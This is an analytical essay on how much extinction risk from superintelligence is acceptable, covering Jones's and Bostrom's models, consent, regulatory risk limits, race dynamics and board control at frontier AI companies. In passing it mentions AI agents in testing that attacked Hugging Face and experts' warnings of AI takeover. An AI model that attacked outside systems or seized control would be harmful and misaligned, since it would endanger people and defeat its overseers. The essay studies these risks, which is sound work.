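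How soon society should switch the AI off depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If γ is 2, the multiple rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase is enough and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below the starting multiple of 6, and society should never switch the AI on.

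In a second version, the danger comes all at once when society adopts AI. Jones worked out the highest risk worth accepting:

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. The benefit of longer life has no such limit, and Jones describes it as being in the same units as extinction because both change people's chance of being alive.

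Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since all future generations are at stake. It climbs above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean a larger population at every future date. Anyone who doubts that a larger population is worth a 90% risk of extinction has a reason to reject this way of adding up welfare.

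Jones did not offer these figures as a safety limit. He calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to allow a pause. Under corrected code that Houlden posted in 2025, pausing is best in some cases. Jones also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people see the second as worse, and that accepting their view would lower the cut-offs.

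The models are probably most useful for showing what a defender of fast development has to believe. Greater wealth alone justifies a risk of a few percent at most, unless people value additional wealth unusually highly. Anyone defending a risk of 10% or 20% has to argue that AI would greatly lengthen lives, and show that people could not get most of those extra years more safely by waiting or by using narrower medical systems.

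The amount of risk that is rational for humanity to take can differ from the amount that is in a company's own interest. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors, even ones who want to survive, should be willing to gamble more.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction a subject of academic study, surprised many of his readers with a 2026 paper that compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. He argues that forgoing superintelligence is not safe either, because without it everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades.

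He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer average life than never launching if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

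Never launching is not the only alternative, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. In his simplest model of timing, waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the death rate with it, and k the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the results. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years.

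These delays are too short because Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years that people have left. The current rate is about 0.75% (60 million deaths among 8.2 billion people), because most people alive today are not close to death. With 0.75% in the same formula, the eight months become about eleven years, though the true answer is somewhat less because the death rate of people now living will rise as they age. So even if only present people count and superintelligence would let them live for centuries, a 20% risk that researchers are steadily reducing is a reason to wait for years.

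Bostrom's later models add impatience, risk aversion and a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. He summarizes the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the necessary capability, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This depends on companies being willing to stop after racing to that capability, when they have the most to lose by stopping. It also assumes that a system is fairly safe to study before deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

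Many of the replies were about what Bostrom leaves out. One critic in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* wrote that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance: if only living people count and only AI can make them immortal, then of course humanity should gamble everything on AI. Another participant defended Bostrom, arguing that people save little for posterity and have fewer and fewer children, so they may care less about humanity's distant future than they claim to. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He considers it one part of a more plausible view and thinks its implications are worth knowing. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but quoting the 97% as a level of risk he thinks acceptable would misrepresent him.

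Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not say a word about consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more serious, because a surgeon who operates without a patient's permission wrongs the patient, however good the odds. Humanity also differs from a single patient in that its members have conflicting interests. Bostrom himself notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so any launch date that suits some people endangers others for a benefit they would rather wait for.

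### Rights and consent

A strict right not to be endangered without permission would forbid almost everything. As Hansson observes, anyone who drives through a town slightly raises its residents' risk of death. The right could lapse when the probability is small enough, but Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who posed the problem in 1974, saw that this fits poorly with the usual idea of rights, on which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If no theft is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probability of killing someone would be too small to matter, or where to draw the line.

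Requiring everyone's permission doesn't work either. If each person had a veto, a single resident could stop all driving or heating in a town. Hansson says the result would be "a society of stalemates". Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. But cautious people and risk-takers would agree to different things, and nobody has shown which rule for handling risk they would all accept.

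Hansson proposes elsewhere that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving meets this condition because people who live near roads also use them or eat food that came by lorry, and each imposes on others roughly the risk that others impose on them. Frontier AI does not currently meet it, because a few companies impose the risk and nobody imposes a comparable risk on them. Some people will also gain enormously if it goes well, but no institution guarantees a share to a farmer in Malawi who faces the same chance of extinction as an AI company employee in San Francisco. Under this proposal, AI developers could justify themselves by lowering the risk and making the benefits reach those who bear it.

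Häggström agrees that individual vetoes would amount to a ban on large projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he says developers should have at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could ask for that consent. An American election reaches only about 4% of the people at risk. The agreement of many governments would be a rough substitute, since some of them do not answer to their own citizens.

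A majority might also lack the right to consent on behalf of everyone else. People who lose a vote on a motorway or a power station can usually accept the result because they can campaign to reverse it, but they could not reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control. Children would not have had a vote. These are good reasons to ask for more than a bare majority, as many constitutions do for amendments, but they don't justify a company going ahead without any vote.

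Existing polls suggest that developers lack even the American public's consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the result because it published the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a prohibition, in October 2025. However, the paper says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure. It also cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a finding that about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development.

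People readily agree that something should be safe first when the question mentions no downside to waiting. The 64% figure might shrink if pollsters added that waiting could delay a cure for cancer, or that China might not wait. These polls are therefore weak evidence that Americans would vote for a ban. They are better evidence against the claim that the public has accepted the risk, because most respondents wanted a condition that developers have not met.

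### The limits that other industries work under

Many safety regulators work with fixed limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial activity, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a firm must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Hansson found that the most commonly proposed limits for deadly risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that it is difficult to find any above 1 in 10,000.

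People who work on AI give far higher figures. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. If the risk were the same each year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, which is 100 times the British limit and 10,000 times the level the regulator calls broadly acceptable. In November Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no number, and a takeover might not kill everyone, but even a 10% risk over three years would be about 3.5% a year.

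Other estimates are in the same range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. It quotes Amodei's 10% to 25% as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is broader than extinction. Amodei gave no period, but even spread over a century, 10% would be about 0.1% a year, ten times the British limit.

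Part of the gap arises because the British figures apply to a single activity, such as one chemical plant, while the AI estimates cover a whole industry. If five companies contributed equally to a 10% risk over a decade, each would account for about 2%, or 0.2% a year, which is still 20 times the limit. The limits also concern one person's chance of dying, such as the chance that an explosion kills a particular neighbour. They were never meant for events that would kill everyone, and a limit for extinction should surely be stricter.

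A fair objection is that people accept greater danger for greater benefits, and chemical plants offer nothing as valuable as a cure for ageing. Hansson also warns that the risk levels he reports do not become acceptable just because people accept them. A fixed limit is a convention. Its advantage is that people who profit from an activity cannot justify exceeding it by imagining larger benefits, as they can with an expected-value calculation.

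Any limit has to cover a company's whole programme over time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2%, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". He meant the total risk from continued development. Häggström points out that if each company applied such a figure to each new model separately, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases at 2% each would be 0.98³⁵, or just under a half.

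### When nobody knows the odds

All these numbers are guesses, because there are no past cases of superintelligence being built from which to calculate a rate of extinction. According to Roussel and colleagues, the median expert forecast of extinction is often around 5%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Sceptics conclude that such guesses are worthless as a basis for policy.

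Risk estimates are too imprecise to support fine distinctions, so it would be foolish to approve a project at 4.8% and forbid it at 5%. But treating an unknown risk as zero is also a guess, and a convenient one for whoever wants to proceed. Hansson gives the example of someone who checks a revolver, finds it empty, and would normally say they know it is unloaded. If another person then points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger, they can reasonably refuse, because what counts as knowing depends on what happens if they are wrong. He adds that when experts state a probability, most of the danger may come from the chance that they are mistaken.

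Testing can narrow the range, but not by enough. Toxicologists have the same problem. Hansson estimates that even a sensitive study of a common disease can miss an extra lifetime risk of death of 1 in 100, while people commonly want to keep such risks below 1 in 100,000. Regulators can compensate with a safety factor, allowing only a thousandth of the lowest dose at which a study could detect harm, but AI has no dose to reduce. Engineers can show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses by running it about 30,000 times without a failure, but nobody can run such trials when a single failure could end the world. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

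Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem. Their report, dated 1946, after the test had gone ahead, found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and said that the risks needed further research. The physicists and OpenAI both turned out to be right about the immediate danger. But in both cases the organisation that wanted to go ahead also decided that the remaining doubt was small enough.

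A developer can have clear duties without knowing how large the risk is. It can look hard for dangers and publish what it finds, including results that count against it. Before it has an expensive model that it wants to use, it can decide what evidence would make it stop. It can prefer reversible steps, such as running a model on its own computers rather than publishing the weights. It can let people who do not profit from the project judge whether the evidence is good enough. And because the developer bears the burden of proof, as Häggström also argues, not knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 20% does not justify going ahead.

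## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A company can accept that the risk of building superintelligence is too high and still build it, because it expects others to take the same risk with less care. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he gave this as his colleagues' reasoning: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In steps, the argument is:

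1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever our company does.
2. Our company would build it more safely than the others would.
3. Being at the frontier lets our company improve how the others behave.
4. So the world is safer if our company builds it, and we should.

### Whether it would happen anyway

The best-known philosophical treatment of this argument is *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). It opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that this reasoning would excuse a great deal, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do it.

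The argument is still hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because the scientist can reply that he is taking a job that an equally able person would otherwise take, and that if everyone did only that, there would be no more weapons research than before.

Glover's more promising reply is that taking the job has other effects. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead and campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues. Glover concedes that these effects may be too small to matter if the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other job offers. The head of a frontier developer is in a very different position, because rivals, investors and governments watch what the company does.

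Glover also separates outcomes that either happen or don't, such as winning an election, from harms that come in degrees, such as a power cut that lasts slightly longer for every heater left on. In the second case, he holds that someone who contributes a hundredth of the harm has done that much harm, even if nobody could notice it. Otherwise 100 bandits could each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates, leave the village without lunch, and each claim to have harmed nobody.

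Someone may build superintelligence whatever any one company does. But every company that advances the frontier makes it arrive somewhat sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time. So a company can be right that someone else will build it and still be responsible for how much it shortened that time.

Later philosophers looked at cases where nobody knows whether a contribution matters. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan argues from expected value. A shopper who buys one chicken probably changes nothing, but if every twenty-fifth purchase makes the butcher order 25 more, the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered. Julia Nefsky replied that in some cases of collective harm, no single contribution makes a difference. A race among a handful of companies seems closer to Kagan's example, since one company's withdrawal could allow the others to slow down, and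 even a small chance of that would matter a great deal.

Whether the companies' prediction comes true also depends partly on what they do. If five developers each carry on because they expect the other four to, the prediction comes true only because all five believe it. Joe Benton points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that "this is technology that we are choosing to build". But some developers and governments want to win, and they might carry on even if the reluctant ones stopped. It is reasonable to expect that someone will eventually build superintelligence if it is possible, but treating this as certain is much harder to defend.

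### Whether every company can be the safest

The founders of successive AI companies have given similar reasons for starting them. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 to take a more careful approach. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that each American company now claims that only it will deploy AI morally.

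At most one AI company can be the safest, so if five each believe they are, at least four are wrong. An outsider who knows nothing else about them should give each claim at most a one in five chance of being true.

Some evidence, though, comes from Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Benton notes that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but thinks this is partly luck. These accounts suggest that Anthropic is more careful than its main rival, but that doesn't mean it is careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that one can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient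 to meet the moment".

A company that relies on this argument also has a motive to think badly of its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of other developers, so the more charitably it sees them, the harder its own conduct is to defend. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". The distrust may still be justified, but outsiders with no stake in the answer should be the ones to compare the company with its rivals.

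### The Race to the Top

Amodei says Anthropic can make the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic hopes to lead by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and it relies on something like market forces to make other companies adopt them. He distinguishes this strategy from racing to finish a safe AI before less careful rivals finish theirs.

His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure, and that rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

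Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, despite many mistakes.

Some of that record supports him. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee. The White House accord that month advocated similar steps across the industry. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, and with making real sacrifices, such as moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

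It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused, partly because the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies in 2023. Other companies can set examples too. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which developers normally guard closely, and Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch". Rivals can also copy a retreat, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to abandon a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

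Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the AI race. It pushed the frontier forward, and Chinese developers trained their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. It also pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's strategy changed gradually. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

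This is one former employee's judgement, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Events in 2022 give some support to both sides. Anthropic had a working version of Claude that summer but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic had shown that it would give up a lead for safety, but it had delayed the race by a few months at most.

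### Weighing the effects

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. If the company joins the race, it has a one in three chance of being first, in which case the risk is 10%. If a rival is first, the risk is 17%, because the company's example has lowered it from 20%. The overall risk is then (1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 17%), or about 14.7%. Joining lowers the risk by about 5.3 percentage points, so the case for joining fails if the company also speeds up the race enough to raise the risk by more than that.

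| Assumption | Risk if the company joins | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.7% | 5.3 points lower |
| Its rivals do not improve | 16.7% | 3.3 points lower |
| It turns out to be as risky as its rivals were | 18% | 2 points lower |
| It never comes first, but its rivals still improve | 17% | 3 points lower |
| As above, but a faster race adds 6 points | 20.7% | 0.7 points higher |

If each extra year of safety work would cut the risk by a tenth, the benefit of joining disappears once the company brings superintelligence forward by about three years. On these figures, someone who thinks Anthropic has changed the arrival date by only a few months could accept the argument.

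The benefit of joining also depends on how likely the rest of the world would be to stop. If staying out leaves more than about a 27% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, and joining removes that chance, then staying out is safer.

More than half of the benefit remains even if the company never comes first, as long as its rivals still improve as much. This supports Anthropic's earlier aim of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. But Amodei says the Race to the Top works less powerfully for a company that isn't leading, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

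Actual estimates of these quantities are much too rough to establish a difference of five points, and a company that wants to build can easily choose figures that favour building. Even if its figures are right, a 14.7% risk is far above what safety regulators allow. The argument could justify joining a dangerous race, but it would also give the company a strong reason to help end it.

Some people would refuse to take part even if they calculated that taking part would lead to a better outcome. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Glover attributes a refusal to do the wrong oneself to a "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. He is suspicious of the principle because, in this case,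 nineteen more people would die so that the traveller could avoid killing anyone.

An AI company has a weaker case for taking part than the traveller. He did nothing to bring about the execution, whereas frontier developers help to create the race. He knows what will happen if he refuses, but they can only guess at their effect on the race. The captives would presumably want him to accept, while most Americans polled want superintelligence to wait until it is demonstrably safe.

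### Leaving and staying

Employees face a smaller version of the same argument, since someone else will probably do their job if they resign. Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left after four months. He objected mainly to the race itself, whereas others have resigned over a company's internal safety culture. He called entering the race's final stage "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack". He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

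Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which would have vested two months later, but kept his OpenAI shares. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the companies' chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown. Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do Coxon's research, so the main effect of his leaving was public attention, the kind of side effect Glover had in mind. The attention may have been so great because such resignations were rare, and a hundredth would probably attract much less.

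Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. He admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but wrote that it was "trying its best". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone.

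If someone else would do an employee's job equally well, it makes little difference whether the employee resigns or stays, so being replaceable is a weak reason for staying. An employee who stays to reduce the risk therefore has to claim that a replacement would probably be less careful, even if the replacement would contribute just as much to the race. Hubinger can plausibly claim this because he has worked on these problems for almost a decade. The claim is much less convincing from someone whose main job is to make models more capable.

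In October Bengio asked employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue", especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that for years he had avoided the thought that his own research could do harm.

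Bengio could also offer them work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, but the offer also fits Glover's point that refusing one job frees a person to do a better one. Benton moved to the independent evaluator METR because he thinks the public will not demand restraint while it cannot see what happens inside AI companies.

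If everyone who cared about safety took Bengio's advice, the companies would still have their computing power but would lose the employees most likely to object to how they used it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined the company in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He supports restraining AI capabilities, but thought this might be the most useful thing he could do. He said he would leave if his impact or his freedom to speak no longer justified staying.

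Carlsmith's reasoning is probably the best case for staying, because few outsiders could have as much influence on how a widely used model behaves. The case is strongest for people who work on safety and have decided beforehand what would make them leave. Deciding beforehand matters because people find it hard to notice their own excuses. Zarkesh had doubts while still at Anthropic but saw the extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving.

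### Whether competitive pressure is an excuse

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement does not ask anyone to slow down immediately and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

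Competitive pressure convincingly explains why companies keep going, since one that slows down can lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, but it is a much weaker excuse. English criminal law allows a defence of duress to some people who break the law under threat of death or serious injury, but not if the charge is murder. Losing market share is a much milder threat than death or injury, and AI could do far more harm than a single murder.

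Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented when he signed that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Companies that are unwilling to stop alone may still be able to, and Anthropic showed in November that a company can at least delay a training run by itself. The companies also pressure one another to continue. A junior engineer can do little about that, but a chief executive decides how hard the company competes, so the pressure excuses Amodei less than it excuses most of the other signatories.

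If a company cannot safely slow down alone, it has a stronger duty to help bring about a joint slowdown. Signing a statement is a start, but a company's lobbying for or against binding rules is better evidence of what it wants. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hawkish view of its competitors and China has hampered cooperation. A company that obstructs common rules cannot fairly use their absence as an excuse for racing. However, Benton notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which only governments can change.

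## Who inside a company can stop a project

Even when a company is free to stop a project, someone inside it must have the authority to do so and keep that authority long enough for the decision to last. Company law mostly determines who has this authority, but keeping it also depends on staff, money and computing power.

### What directors owe, and to whom

In an American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care (informing themselves before they decide) and loyalty (acting in good faith for the company, not for themselves). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes boards to put shareholders' financial interests first. The people who would die in an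 AI catastrophe have none of these rights unless they own shares.

These duties rarely force a board to build anything. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, defer to decisions that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board that cancelled a training run because a disaster would ruin the company would almost certainly win in court. Its case would be weaker if it said it was giving up profit to protect humanity. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's directors had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community-minded culture.

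Directors have the least freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so high.

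The directors of a public benefit corporation, which both Anthropic and OpenAI are, have more discretion. Because they must balance the public's interests with shareholders', they could turn down a rich buyer they thought reckless. But Delaware's statute protects almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, including one that favours release. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on an exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% was about $19 billion. Its stock-market listing in November lowered the threshold to $2 million, so many more shareholders could sue, though they would still have to show that the directors' choice was close to indefensible.

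A company can also give the status up. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation and had dropped the designation by May 2024.

### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware law also requires directors to monitor the company. The rule is named after Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals, whose case a Delaware court decided in 1996. Directors violate it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore the problems it reveals. Shareholders who sue under this rule rarely win because they must prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

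Two cases show that judges expect a board to oversee safety when the company's main product can kill. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upwards.

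Safety is surely as central to a frontier developer as clean factories are to an ice cream maker. The developer's board should therefore have a committee on catastrophic risk, regular reports from the people who test the models, and a way to receive warnings critical of executives without going through those executives.

However, Caremark governs how a board handles information and places few limits on what the board then decides. Directors who heard that a project carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, discussed it properly and voted to continue would probably have met the duty. Most successful claims also involve broken laws, and judges are reluctant to second-guess lawful business risks. Damages usually go to the company, and only after the harm has happened. These are also Delaware cases, which do not bind SpaceX, the owner of xAI since February 2026, because SpaceX moved its legal home to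 Texas in 2024.

### Who holds the vetoes

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation chooses all the company's directors, although it owns only 26% of the business. Its safety committee has explicit power to halt releases, but that power would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the chief executive and the board make the decisions about training and testing.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

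At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control the other three seats through the single share that gives them their voting majority, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders cannot agree, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses once their joint voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

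The trust's power lies almost entirely in choosing people. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed with training or release. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes an important exception. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose, it must be approved by both the board and the trust, whose members have no financial stake.

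That is a valuable safeguard, but its strength depends on who the trustees are and whether they fill the board seats they control. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust had left one of its four board seats empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. Amodei, as chief executive, could have decided an even split that month, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

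Others can change the trust or try to enforce its terms. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule it. Sharma reports that an outside investor who thinks the trustees are neglecting their purpose can go to court only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the May valuation, such a stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Meta, Google and SpaceX have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds roughly 60% of its votes. Musk runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes. Either board could object to a project or even dismiss its chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google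 ended those talks in 2021.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who can block a release or a training run | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The chief executive or the board; the safety committee can also halt releases | The board, which the foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The chief executive or the board; the trust if the case rests on rivals' risks | The board, most of which the trust can replace |
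| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, or a board he can replace | In practice, nobody against his will |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Alphabet's chief executive or board | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk, or a board he can replace | In practice, nobody against his will |

The White House accord of September 2026, which Meta and xAI also signed, calls for "independent board oversight" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board seems unlikely to be independent of the person who elects it.

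### What happened when a board used its power

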